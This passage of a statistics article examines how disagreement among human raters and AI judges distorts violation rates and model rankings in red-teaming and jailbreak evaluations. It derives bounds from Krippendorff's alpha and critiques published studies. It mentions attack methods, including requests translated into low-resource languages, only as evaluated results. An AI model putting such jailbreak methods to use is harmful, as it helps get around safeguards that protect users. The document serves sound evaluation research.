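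The alpha of 0.76 for action safety, the study's most important label, is also uncertain. Pairwise agreement of 88.9% among three annotators means they split on 14 of the 84 actions. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.87, so the true value could be below 0.667.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language scored the responses for harmfulness, helpfulness and comprehension. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 across models, languages and dimensions. Every value met the study's minimum of 0.60, for which it cited Landis and Koch, but 0.64 would have failed Krippendorff's lower threshold.

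The highest alpha values are weak evidence that annotators agreed independently. Alpha was perfect for refusals in every language, but software had first flagged likely refusals by keyword, and the annotators then confirmed them. They may have agreed because they both accepted the software's suggestion.

Disagreement about harmful content was low, at 2.5% to 4.7% depending on the language, but some models produced few harmful responses. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160 responses, or about 120 for each model in each language. Qwen3 32B's harm rate in Yoruba was 1%, or about one response in 120, mostly because the model did not understand the prompts. With so few harmful responses, a kappa for harmfulness would depend on one or two labels.

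Higher coefficients in one study do not show that its annotators were better than those in the other. Shang and colleagues deliberately included outputs on which their AI judges had disagreed, along with both safe and unsafe actions. The difficult outputs probably lowered agreement, while the mix of safe and unsafe actions tends to raise alpha. Anyanwu and colleagues used a different coefficient, and their annotators agreed on guidelines and worked examples before they began. Such preparation is good practice, but Krippendorff lists undocumented training among the things that inflate agreement.

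Two panels are comparable if they label the same responses under the same written policy, without consulting each other. When that is impossible, comparing their coefficients is of little use unless readers also know the number of raters, how the team chose the responses, and how many flags the raters agreed on and how many they disputed.

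## How low agreement distorts the reported violation rate

An alpha of 0.40 is a sign of noisy labels, but it doesn't show whether the noise makes the reported violation rate too high or too low. Under certain assumptions, though, alpha limits how far the reported rate can be from the true rate.

### When errors raise the rate and when they lower it

The reported rate combines the violations that raters catch with the harmless responses that they wrongly flag:

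q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Subtracting p gives the error in the rate:

q − p = (1 − p)(1 − Sp) − p(1 − Se)

The first term is the share of all responses that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are missed violations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent expression for the bias of an AI judge.

Random rating errors cancel out only if false alarms and misses are equally numerous, and when violations are rare there are far more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a rater judges 90% of responses correctly and tosses a coin for the rest, which gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95. If 50 of 1,000 responses are violations, the rater will on average miss two or three of them and wrongly flag 47 or 48 harmless responses. The reported rate is then 9.5%, nearly twice the true 5%. Labelling 100,000 responses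 would not correct this, because the reported rate would still be close to 9.5%, with less random variation.

The same picture works for other raters. A rater with a J between 0 and 1 has the same error rates as someone who knows the right answer for a share J of responses and guesses on the others, flagging a share g of them, where g = (1 − Sp)/(1 − J). The reported rate is a weighted average of the true rate and this guessing rate:

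q = J × p + (1 − J) × g

Errors therefore pull the reported rate towards g. They inflate a true rate below g and shrink one above it. For the coin-tosser, g is 50%. For a more cautious rater with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, g is about 9%. Their reported rates would be:

| True rate | Coin-tosser (Se 0.95, Sp 0.95) | Cautious rater (Se 0.80, Sp 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
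| 5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 64.4% |

The cautious rater misses four times as many violations as the coin-tosser but reports a more accurate rate when violations are rare. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of medical and epidemiological methods, Walter and Irwig (1988) conclude that specificity errors usually bias a rate more than sensitivity errors. At a true rate of 5%, lowering specificity by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to the reported rate, while lowering sensitivity by one point removes only 0.05.

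### How alpha depends on accuracy

A team without trusted labels cannot calculate sensitivity (Se) or specificity (Sp), but it can calculate alpha, which is related to both. Suppose two raters have the same Se and Sp, and their errors are conditionally independent given the true label.

The raters disagree about a violation when one flags it and the other passes it, which happens with probability 2 × Se × (1 − Se). For a harmless response the probability is 2 × Sp × (1 − Sp). The observed disagreement is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of response is:

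Do = 2 × [p × Se × (1 − Se) + (1 − p) × Sp × (1 − Sp)]

In a large sample, two labels drawn from the whole pool differ with probability

De = 2 × q × (1 − q)

The quantity q(1 − q) is the variance of a single yes/no label. Like any variance, it splits into variation within the two groups of responses and variation between them:

q(1 − q) = p × Se × (1 − Se) + (1 − p) × Sp × (1 − Sp) + p(1 − p)J²

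The last term contains J because raters flag a share Se of violations and a share 1 − Sp of harmless responses, and these shares differ by J. Doubling both sides gives De = Do + 2p(1 − p)J². Since alpha is (De − Do)/De, it follows that

alpha ≈ p(1 − p)J² / (q(1 − q))

The relation is approximate only because it omits alpha's small-sample term. Kraemer (1979) derived it for kappa in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* and noted that the observed rate is generally a biased estimate of the true rate.

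Two raters who each correctly label 95% of violating responses and 95% of safe ones would have an alpha of 0.45 at a true violation rate of 5%. Kraemer uses these numbers to show that accurate observers can have a low coefficient when cases are rare. But these raters would report a violation rate of 9.5%, almost twice the true one, and a reader who dismissed the low alpha because violations are rare would accept that rate.

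Alpha cannot replace sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), because a team that knows only alpha and the reported rate q has two numbers from which to find three unknowns, Se, Sp and the true rate p. If the reported rate equals the true rate, alpha equals J², where J = Se + Sp − 1. An alpha of 0.40 would then mean a J of about 0.63. But raters whose reported rate is much too high or much too low could produce the same alpha.

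### How far the true rate can be from the reported one

Knowing two of the numbers still puts limits on the third. These limits are easiest to write in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the rate, so a rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

In the guessing picture, raters correctly flag a share J of the violations without guessing, so q is at least J × p. They also correctly pass a share J of the harmless responses without guessing, so 1 − q is at least J × (1 − p). If J is positive, it therefore cannot exceed q/p or (1 − q)/(1 − p). Putting each of these limits in place of J in the formula for alpha gives

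alpha ≤ [(1 − p)/p] × [q/(1 − q)]

alpha ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − q)/q]

Rearranging the two inequalities puts the true odds between two multiples of the reported odds:

alpha × q/(1 − q) ≤ p/(1 − p) ≤ (1/alpha) × q/(1 − q)

For a reported rate of 10%, the limits are:

| Alpha | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate | Harmless responses flagged at the lowest rate | Violations missed at the highest rate |
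|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.2% | 12.2% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 0.667 | 6.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% | 30% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 6.0% | 54% |
| 0.20 | 2.2% | 35.7% | 8.0% | 72% |

The last two columns describe the raters who would produce each extreme. At the lowest true rate, their only errors are false alarms (harmless responses they flag), and at the highest, their only errors are missed violations. Real raters make both kinds of error, so the true rate will usually be somewhere inside the range, but q and alpha alone are not enough to narrow that range. Neither extreme is absurd. With an alpha of 0.40, the lowest rate requires only that raters wrongly flag one harmless response in 17.

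When violations are rare, odds and rates are nearly the same, so the true rate lies roughly between alpha × q and q/alpha, where q is the reported rate. At Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800, the true rate could be about a fifth lower than the reported one or a quarter higher. At his lower threshold of 0.667, it could be a third lower or 50% higher. An error that large matters to a company that has promised to keep violations below 12%, because a reported rate of 10% could then mean a true rate of about 15%.

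The 200 example responses from earlier sections had a reported rate of 5% and an alpha of 0.37, which puts the true rate between 1.9% and 12.5%. That range includes both of the true rates that an earlier section found to fit those labels, 2% and 5%. Sampling error makes the range much wider. The bootstrap interval for alpha went down to 0.06, and at that value the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 47%.

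### What the bound assumes

The derivation depends on the following assumptions:

- Each response either is or is not a violation of the policy.
- The raters have the same sensitivity and the same specificity.
- The raters' errors are conditionally independent.
- J is positive, meaning that raters flag violations more often than harmless responses.
- Alpha and the reported rate describe the same kind of responses and the same yes/no label, and the sample is large.

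The formula requires the two raters to be equally accurate, but the bound does not. If one rater is more accurate or stricter than the other, alpha is no higher than the formula gives for their average J, so the bound still holds for the average of their two rates, although it may be wider than necessary.

Conditional independence matters much more, because raters who make the same errors agree more often, which makes the bound too narrow. In an extreme case, neither rater recognises a certain kind of coded slur that appears in half the violations. If the raters make no other errors, alpha is 1 and the bound puts the true rate exactly at the reported one, although the true rate is twice as high. Milder forms are common. Walter and Irwig point out that some cases are easy for everyone and others are borderline, which is enough to make errors coincide. Among AI judges, *Agreement Overstates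 Evidence* (2026) found that the most accurate models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The next section covers the reasons human red-teamers make the same errors.

Alpha depends on J², so it cannot show whether J is positive. Two raters who both mistakenly entered 1 for "safe" could have a perfect alpha and report 95% violations instead of 5%. This error is easy to spot in the overall rate but harder in a small category of harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), AI judges were almost unanimous about several kinds of behaviour but consistently failed to match human labels.

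#### Harm that comes in degrees

The assumption that each response has a yes/no answer is doubtful when harm comes in degrees and the policy sets a cutoff on that scale. In *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, Uebersax objects that criticisms of kappa for varying with base rates assume one specific model of how people reach a diagnosis. The paper's alternative is a curve showing the probability of a positive diagnosis at each level of severity.

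Kraemer calculates that if two graded measurements of severity have a correlation of 0.70, which researchers often consider acceptable, and a cutoff turns them into yes/no labels, the kappa for those labels is at most 0.49. Kappa reaches that maximum when the cutoff divides the cases in half, and it falls as either label becomes rarer.

Rating errors can raise the reported violation rate even when they are as often too high as too low. Suppose severity follows a bell curve, and each rater's impression is the response's real severity plus random error of this kind. If the correlation between raters' impressions is 0.70 and the reported rate is 10%, the true rate is about 6.3%. The reported rate is higher because more responses lie just below the violation threshold than just above it, so more are wrongly counted as violations than are missed. Alpha would be about 0.41, for which the bound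 gives a range of 4.4% to 21.3%. This range still contains the true rate, even though raters in this example are more likely to err on the same borderline responses.

#### Error rates from a different set of responses

Raters' error rates can change with the material, so alpha has to be calculated from the same responses as the published rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tests models with prompts that try to get around their safeguards, shows how large the change can be. On 859 responses labelled by people, its automated judge missed 16.4% of the violations and flagged 37.9% of the safe responses.

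If the judge had made errors at those rates on the benchmark, the misclassification equation would give a reported violation rate of at least 37.9%, even for models that never broke the policy. But the benchmark's reported rates were 11.08% for ordinary harmful requests and 18.65% for the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's responses than on the calibration set, probably because the calibration set contained more responses that were hard to judge. Correcting the published violation rates with the published error rates would therefore be a mistake. Maple and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as precise estimates.

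### How the combining rule changes the rate

When several people label each response, the team needs a rule for combining their labels into one verdict. The choice of rule can affect the reported violation rate more than the raters' accuracy does.

Suppose 10% of responses are violations, and three conditionally independent raters each have a sensitivity of 0.669 and a specificity of 0.963 (0.6692 and 0.9632 before rounding). Each rater alone would report 10%, because misses and false alarms happen to balance, and alpha would be 0.40. If any one flag is enough, the panel misses a violation only when all three raters miss it, with probability 0.331³, or 3.6%. But a harmless response has to get past all three, and the chance of that is only 0.963³, or about 89%. The common rules give these results:

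| Rule | Violations flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the raters' own rates | 66.9% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Any flag counts | 96.4% | 10.6% | 19.2% |
| Majority | 74.4% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| All must flag | 30.0% | under 0.01% | 3.0% |

The same labels can therefore yield a rate of 3% or 19%. Majority vote is the most accurate way to label individual responses, getting 2.9% of them wrong compared with 6.6% for a single rater. Yet its violation rate is further from the true rate than a single rater's, because it removes nearly all the false alarms that had been offsetting the missed violations. A team that needs accurate labels, for example to train a safety classifier, has good reason to use majority vote, but those labels may not give a more accurate rate.

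If one flag is enough to count a response as a violation, the rate also rises with the number of raters. Adding two raters of the same quality would raise it from 19.2% to about 25%, with no change in the model. If all raters must flag the response, the rate falls as raters are added. Teams that use either rule can compare their rates only if every response gets the same number of labels.

False alarms add up in the same way when a team collects several responses to a prompt and counts the prompt as a success if a judge flags any of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, the judge has a 72% chance of flagging at least one of 25 harmless responses.

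X-ray readings in Walter and Irwig show that the effect is just as large in real data. Three experienced radiologists independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The rate is 10.6% (179 men) if one radiologist's report is enough, 4.5% (76 men) if two must agree and 2.0% (34 men) if all three must. The average of the radiologists' own rates was 5.7%, and alpha for their readings works out at 0.47.

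Walter and Irwig also estimated the true rate, using a statistical model to infer each radiologist's errors from the pattern of agreement. Their estimate was 5.4%, between the any-flag and majority rates, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The model assumes that the radiologists' errors are independent given each case's true status, but Walter and Irwig note that two of the radiologists may have made correlated errors.

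The odds bound applies only to the average of the raters' own rates, because alpha measures agreement between single labels. If the team in the first example applied the bound to its 3.0% rate, which counts only responses that all three raters flagged, an alpha of 0.40 would give a range of 1.2% to 7.2%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. A team that publishes a rate based on majority vote or any other rule should therefore also publish the average of the individual rates.

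These calculations can't show whether a lone flag is an error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most of the demographic groups it studied considered some samples unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. If those raters understood the harm better than the others, a majority vote would remove true violations from the count. The team should choose its rule for combining labels before it sees them, based on what a single flag means under its policy.

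### Comparing two models

Readers often care less about the exact rate than about which of two models is safer. Comparisons survive some kinds of error better than single rates do. If raters have the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the false alarms due to guessing appear in both rates and drop out of the difference:

q₁ − q₂ = J × (p₁ − p₂)

The reported difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J, so the models stay in the right order as long as J is positive. Ratios can shrink much more than differences. Suppose the cautious rater, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, labels responses from two models whose true violation rates are 1% and 3%. The reported rates are 2.8% and 4.3%, so the second model's rate appears to be about one and a half times the first's when it is really three times as high.

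A smaller difference is also harder to detect. Kraemer shows that a comparison based on unreliable labels needs about 1/kappa times as many cases to have the same statistical power as one based on perfect labels. The team can use alpha in place of kappa if it calculates alpha for the two models' responses together. The team would then need 1.25 times as many responses with an alpha of 0.80, and 2.5 times as many with an alpha of 0.40.

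Simulations suggest that purely random errors seldom change the ranking of models much. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models' safety in different countries, flipped labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on the disagreement it observed and at higher rates. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.93 and 0.98. But random flips don't show what would happen if the judge systematically misjudged one model's responses, and *XL-SafetyBench* does not claim to rule out this kind of bias.

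#### Differences that come from the raters

When error rates differ between models, a difference can appear from nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The first system's reported rate is 46% and the second's is 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | First system | Second system |
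|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |
| Alpha for two such raters | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The judge leans towards "safe" on the first system and "unsafe" on the second. Its accuracy and J are the same on both, so neither reveals this difference. Alpha is not part of the original example, but two conditionally independent raters with these error rates would have almost the same alpha on both systems. Similar alphas for two models therefore don't show that the raters treated the models alike.

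When violations are rare, a difference in false alarm rates can easily reverse the ranking of two models by violation rate. Suppose one model breaks the policy in 3% of its responses and another in 5%, and raters catch 80% of the violations from each. The first model gives long, dramatic answers, and raters wrongly flag 5% of its harmless ones. The second gives short answers, and raters wrongly flag only 1% of its harmless ones. The reported rates are then 7.3% for the first model and 5.0% for the second, even though the first breaks the policy less often.

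Similar reversals occur in published results. As an earlier section described, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's moderation tool gave opposite results on whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another case, in which researchers tested one jailbreak on two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The same researchers noticed that their judges often misclassified a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare on other models.

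Comparisons between attack methods have the same problem. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success gave this attack 144 successes out of 150, the highest of the eight. An AI judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 4, the lowest.

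Part of the reason was a false alarm specific to translation. On one model, 31 of the 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor answering it. The attack also produced four responses to each request, and the keyword method needed only one of them to pass.

Errors can also hide a difference. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, three of the eight models had lower violation rates under attack than with plain requests. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them. But some attacks led models to answer in code or unusual formats, which the judge may have failed to decode. Its sensitivity would then have been lower under attack, and the reported rate could have fallen while the true rate rose. The published results cannot distinguish these explanations.

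#### When a reported difference is large enough

The odds bound provides a cautious test for comparisons, because it allows each model to have different error rates. The order of two models is secure if the lowest possible odds for the worse model are still above the highest possible odds for the better one. This happens when

reported odds of the worse model / reported odds of the better model > 1 / (alpha₁ × alpha₂)

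If both alphas are 0.80, the reported odds have to differ by a factor of at least about 1.6 to pass the test. The factor rises to 2.25 with alphas of 0.667 and to 6.25 with alphas of 0.40. Reported rates of 6% and 12%, whose odds differ by a factor of 2.1, would pass at 0.80 but fail at 0.667. If a gap fails the test, differences in the raters' errors could account for it, but the models may still differ in safety. The test relies on the bound's other assumptions and leaves out sampling error, which a team has to consider separately.

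Among the four models in Van Doren and Ford's exercise, one gap in harm rates passes the test and another does not. The alphas are again only a rough guide, because they describe severity ratings. Pixtral 12B had a harm rate of 62% and Qwen VL Plus had 39%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 2.6, and the test requires only 1.8 given their alphas of 0.69 and 0.79, so Pixtral's worse result is unlikely to come from rater error alone. GPT-4o had a rate of 19% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 11%, so their odds differ by a factor of 1.9. The test requires 2.3 for this pair because Claude's alpha was only 0.53. Claude may well have been the safer of the two, but differences in how accurately the annotators judged the two models could explain the gap.

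## What goes wrong when the raters are one team

People who share an office, a training course and a chat channel usually agree more than strangers do. Some of the extra agreement may be a real improvement, because the team has learned the policy, and some may come from members making the same mistakes. Both raise alpha, but shared mistakes can make the odds bound from the last section fail, because it assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated.

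### Working separately and making unrelated errors

Independence can mean two things here. Procedural independence means that each rater labels the responses without seeing the others' labels or discussing the cases. Statistical independence, which earlier sections called conditional independence, is a property of the raters' errors.

A team can enforce the rule by hiding labels and banning talk about cases, but its members' errors may still be related. If a response praises the number 88, a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", two raters who don't know the code will both pass it, even if they have never met. Raters can also wrongly flag the same response. If the policy forbids only instructions that work, every rater who is not a chemist may flag a fluent but useless recipe for a poison.

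Researchers who evaluate medical and veterinary tests face the same problem. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts the assumption of unrelated errors only when two tests rely on different biology, such as examining tissue by eye and detecting a microbe's genetic material. According to *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, tests that work on similar principles tend to agree more often when they are wrong. Two raters with the same background and training may likewise agree because they make the same mistakes.

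### How a shared team breaks each kind

The simplest breach of procedure is letting a rater see a colleague's label, in a shared spreadsheet or a labelling tool, which gives the second rater a starting point. Much of the best evidence comes from the review of research grants, where panels also score free-form text against a loosely worded scale. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, the scientists assigned to an application announce their scores before the rest of the panel score it privately. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the private scores as anchored to the announced ones.

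Conversation has a similar effect even when nobody states a score. For Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, 42 experienced reviewers formed four panels and drew on the same pool of 25 cancer-research applications. In each panel, three reviewers scored an application alone, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications and scored those again. Krippendorff's alpha moved in opposite directions within and between panels:

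| | Assigned reviewers, before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel (average of four) | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Three panels initially gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3. After discussion, they gave it 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0. Each panel had reached a clearer view of the application, but the panels' scores were further apart.

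The fall in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them, because the later scores cover only applications that a panel had already rated fairly well, and a narrower range of quality lowers alpha by itself. Comparing only the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed avoids much of this problem. For these, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, a change of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). There is therefore no sign that discussion brought the panels closer together, though someone who observed only one panel would have seen alpha rise from 0.09 to 0.67.

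Deference can produce agreement very quickly. In one of the panels, all three assigned reviewers had announced a final score of 4 when the chair said that the concerns they had raised were "pretty serious" and that 4 was a very high (good) score. One reviewer changed to 5 and the other two followed at once, though no new fact about the application had come up. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes another panel on which scientists sat with patients and other stakeholders. Scores converged after discussion in every group, and members reported a perceived hierarchy among reviewers. That study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the convergence was due to deference. On a red team, the senior member may have written the policy and may well be right, but if the others follow, the panel has recorded one person's opinion several times.

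Raters who train together can still score responses separately, so shared training affects only their errors. It can reduce them. In *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), 75 professors of public health scored short summaries of proposals. Those who first watched a training video agreed more and scored more accurately, which the study could measure because each summary had a correct score. Red teams usually have no correct scores to check against. If a trainer wrongly teaches that anything in a story is exempt from the policy, agreement about stories will rise and every rater will miss the same violations. Similarly, raters who have studied the same worked examples of ten kinds of violation may all overlook an eleventh kind.

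Similar backgrounds may affect agreement less than discussion and training do, at least among grant reviewers. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, but most of the associations they found were small. Background could matter more when raters judge a coded insult that only some groups recognise.

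#### Agreement calculated after the disputes are over

Adjudication destroys the evidence of disagreement if the team overwrites the first labels. In the earlier sections' example, the two raters disagreed on 12 of 200 responses, and alpha was 0.37. If they settle all 12 and enter the agreed labels under both names, alpha becomes 1.00. This would happen whatever the original alpha was, provided both labels still occur.

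*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, distinguishes coders' agreement before adjudication from the consensus reached afterward. Two people coded each of 118 records on 34 fields, and a third settled their disputes. On the main field, which categorizes each record by what it measured, agreement before adjudication was 89.8%, with a kappa of 0.87. Fifteen free-text fields have a kappa of 1.00, but the survey warns that this figure only reflects the entry of consensus text. The 0.87 also depends on a complete log of disagreements, because where the log had no entry, the survey reconstructed both coders' labels as matching the consensus, which counts any unlogged dispute as agreement.

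In their review of 76 red-teaming papers, Wan and colleagues had one author code each paper and then cross-checked the codes jointly. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot report agreement between coders. Acknowledging this is better than presenting a coefficient from the joint check.

#### The author of an attack as its judge

Red-teamers who judge their own attacks lack both kinds of independence, because they know what they intended and may want the attacks to succeed. If everyone on a panel wrote attacks, they can all lean toward counting attacks as successful even if each member labels alone, especially if their pay or standing depends on successful attacks.

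*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming exercise at Google DeepMind, limited the problem by dividing the work. The 225 red-teamers gave a first opinion on whether their own dialogues had broken a rule, and two other people then rated each of the 8,360 dialogues. Participants could both attack and annotate, but nobody saw the same dialogue twice, so nobody annotated their own. People who attack the model may still share an outlook that affects their ratings.

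### Anthropic's 2022 exercise

The best-known figures on agreement among red-teamers come from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. After each conversation, the crowdworker rated the success of their own attempt from 0 to 4. Anthropic deliberately did not define "harmful" and left that judgment to the crowdworkers.

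To see whether other people shared these judgments, the researchers drew 1,000 attacks at random, 500 on each of two versions of the same model. One version had only a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the other had also gone through training on human feedback. Three reviewers read each transcript and rated the attack on the author's scale. The agreement figures are values of Fleiss' kappa:

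| Raters | Scale | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Author and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Author and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues describe this as poor to fair agreement.

The first figure probably understates how closely the raters agreed on the scale. Fleiss' kappa treats the scores as unordered, so it counts a 3 and a 4 as just as large a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. If four raters give a conversation 3, 3, 4 and 4, four of the six pairs disagree, even though all four raters think the attack succeeded. The rise to 0.49 with two categories suggests that many of the disagreements were of this kind. An ordinal alpha would count them as smaller disagreements, as it did for the newspaper ratings in Hayes and Krippendorff. People outside the company can't easily calculate it for the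 red-team ratings, because the released dataset's documentation lists the author's rating and the reviewers' topic tags but not the reviewers' ratings.

*STAR*, by Weidinger and colleagues, is a loose comparison. It reports an alpha of 0.50 on a four-point scale and 0.47 after merging the scale into two categories. One would expect such a small change if the alpha already counted near misses as partial agreement, but the paper does not name the distance function.

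#### What the author's rating can show

Removing the author raised kappa for the two-category verdict from 0.49 to 0.55. Four raters make six pairs, three among the reviewers and three between a reviewer and the author. If the reviewers' pairs average 0.55 and all six average 0.49, the author's pairs average about 0.43. Authors therefore agreed with reviewers somewhat less than reviewers agreed with each other.

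Author bias is one of several possible explanations for this gap. The authors came from a pool of more than 300 people, each with their own idea of success, while the reviewers came from a much smaller group. The authors also knew what they had been trying to do. Kappa doesn't show which group gave higher ratings, so the same 0.43 could result from authors overrating their attacks or underrating them. Comparing authors' and reviewers' average scores on the same 1,000 attacks would show which group rated them higher. A better design would have each red-teamer rate both their own attacks and a colleague's, with outside reviewers rating all of them. If red-teamers gave higher ratings than the outsiders only on their own attacks, authorship would be the likely cause.

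The question matters because one of the paper's two measures of attack success is the red-teamers' own rating of their attacks. By that measure, about 35% of attacks succeeded. The comparison between models is more reliable than the 35% figure, since the software assigned models at random and red-teamers did not know which one they faced. If they consistently exaggerated their success, that would affect all the models' ratings in much the same way.

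#### What the shared channel can show

The reviewers all came from the freelance platform Upwork and shared a Slack channel, where they could ask the research staff questions, share interesting dialogues and talk with each other. The group had about 15 people when the company surveyed it.

Reviewers could influence each other through the channel, but the paper does not establish that they discussed the sampled transcripts before rating them. It also had no comparison group without a channel, so nobody can tell whether discussion raised the reviewers' agreement of 0.55, or by how much. If it did, reviewers working in isolation would have agreed even less. The gap between 0.55 and 0.43 doesn't settle the question, because either biased authors or reviewers learning from each other would produce it.

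### What shared errors do to alpha

The last section derived alpha for two equally accurate raters with unrelated errors. Shared errors add two terms to the numerator:

alpha ≈ [p(1 − p)J² + p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀] / (q(1 − q))

Here c₁ is the covariance of the two raters' labels among true violations, and c₀ is the covariance among harmless responses. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, which compares ways of evaluating diagnostic tests, defines the first as the probability that both tests are positive minus the product of their sensitivities. For equally accurate raters:

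c₁ = P(both flag a violation) − Se²

c₀ = P(both pass a harmless response) − Sp²

When the raters' errors are unrelated, both covariances are zero and the formula reduces to the old one. The covariances reach their maximums, Se(1 − Se) and Sp(1 − Sp), when the raters always make the same errors. Dividing each covariance by its maximum gives the within-class correlation, r.

If r is the same for violations and harmless responses, the formula becomes much simpler. Let a be the alpha that the raters would have with unrelated errors. Then

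alpha ≈ a + r(1 − a)

Shared errors thus close a fraction r of the gap between a and perfect agreement, and that fraction doesn't depend on how accurate the raters are.

#### The same accuracy with almost twice the alpha

Suppose 10% of responses are violations, and two raters each have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. Both report a rate of 11.5%. With unrelated errors, alpha is 0.37. If the errors have a within-class correlation of 0.5, c₁ is 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.105 and c₀ is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.024. Alpha rises to 0.69:

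| In 1,000 responses | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that both raters flag | 49 | 60 |
| Violations that both raters miss | 9 | 20 |
| Harmless responses that both raters flag | 2 | 24 |
| Responses on which they disagree | 128 | 64 |
| Each rater's reported rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| **Alpha** | **0.37** | **0.69** |

Each rater still misses 30 of the 100 violations and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless responses, so the labels are no more accurate than before. Yet alpha has moved from Krippendorff's "reject" range to the range where he allows tentative conclusions. A correlation of 0.5 is a moderate assumption. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* represents a moderate degree of dependence by setting its covariances halfway between zero and their maximum, which for two equally accurate raters means a correlation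 of 0.5.

The odds bound on the true rate also narrows, from between 4.6% and 25.8% with an alpha of 0.37 to between 8.2% and 15.9% with an alpha of 0.69. Both ranges happen to include the true rate of 10%, but the extra precision in the second has no basis, because the team has learned nothing more about the responses.

#### A shared blind spot

The bound can also fail completely. Suppose 20% of responses are violations, and most of them use insults that few members of the team know. Each rater catches 40% of the violations and never flags a harmless response, so Se is 0.40, Sp is 1, and the team reports a rate of 8%.

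If the raters' misses were unrelated, alpha would be 0.35 and the odds bound would allow a true rate of up to 20%, which is exactly right. But the raters tend to know the same insults, and their labels have a correlation of 0.8 among the violations. Then c₁ is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.192, and

alpha ≈ (0.20 × 0.80 × 0.40² + 0.20 × 0.192) / (0.08 × 0.92) = 0.064 / 0.0736 = 0.87

An alpha of 0.87 passes Krippendorff's stricter threshold. The odds bound now gives a range of 7.0% to 9.1%, and even 9.1% is less than half the true rate. Out of 1,000 responses, the raters disagree on about 19, and both miss about 110 violations. An expert who reviewed only the responses they disagree on would not see those 110.

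Adding raters from the same team would help very little. Suppose the correlation arises because the whole team gives the same verdict on 80% of the violations and its members judge the rest separately. A third member would then flag only about 6 of the 110 violations that the first two missed. An outsider who also catches 40% of violations, but whose misses are unrelated to the team's, would flag about 44 of the 110.

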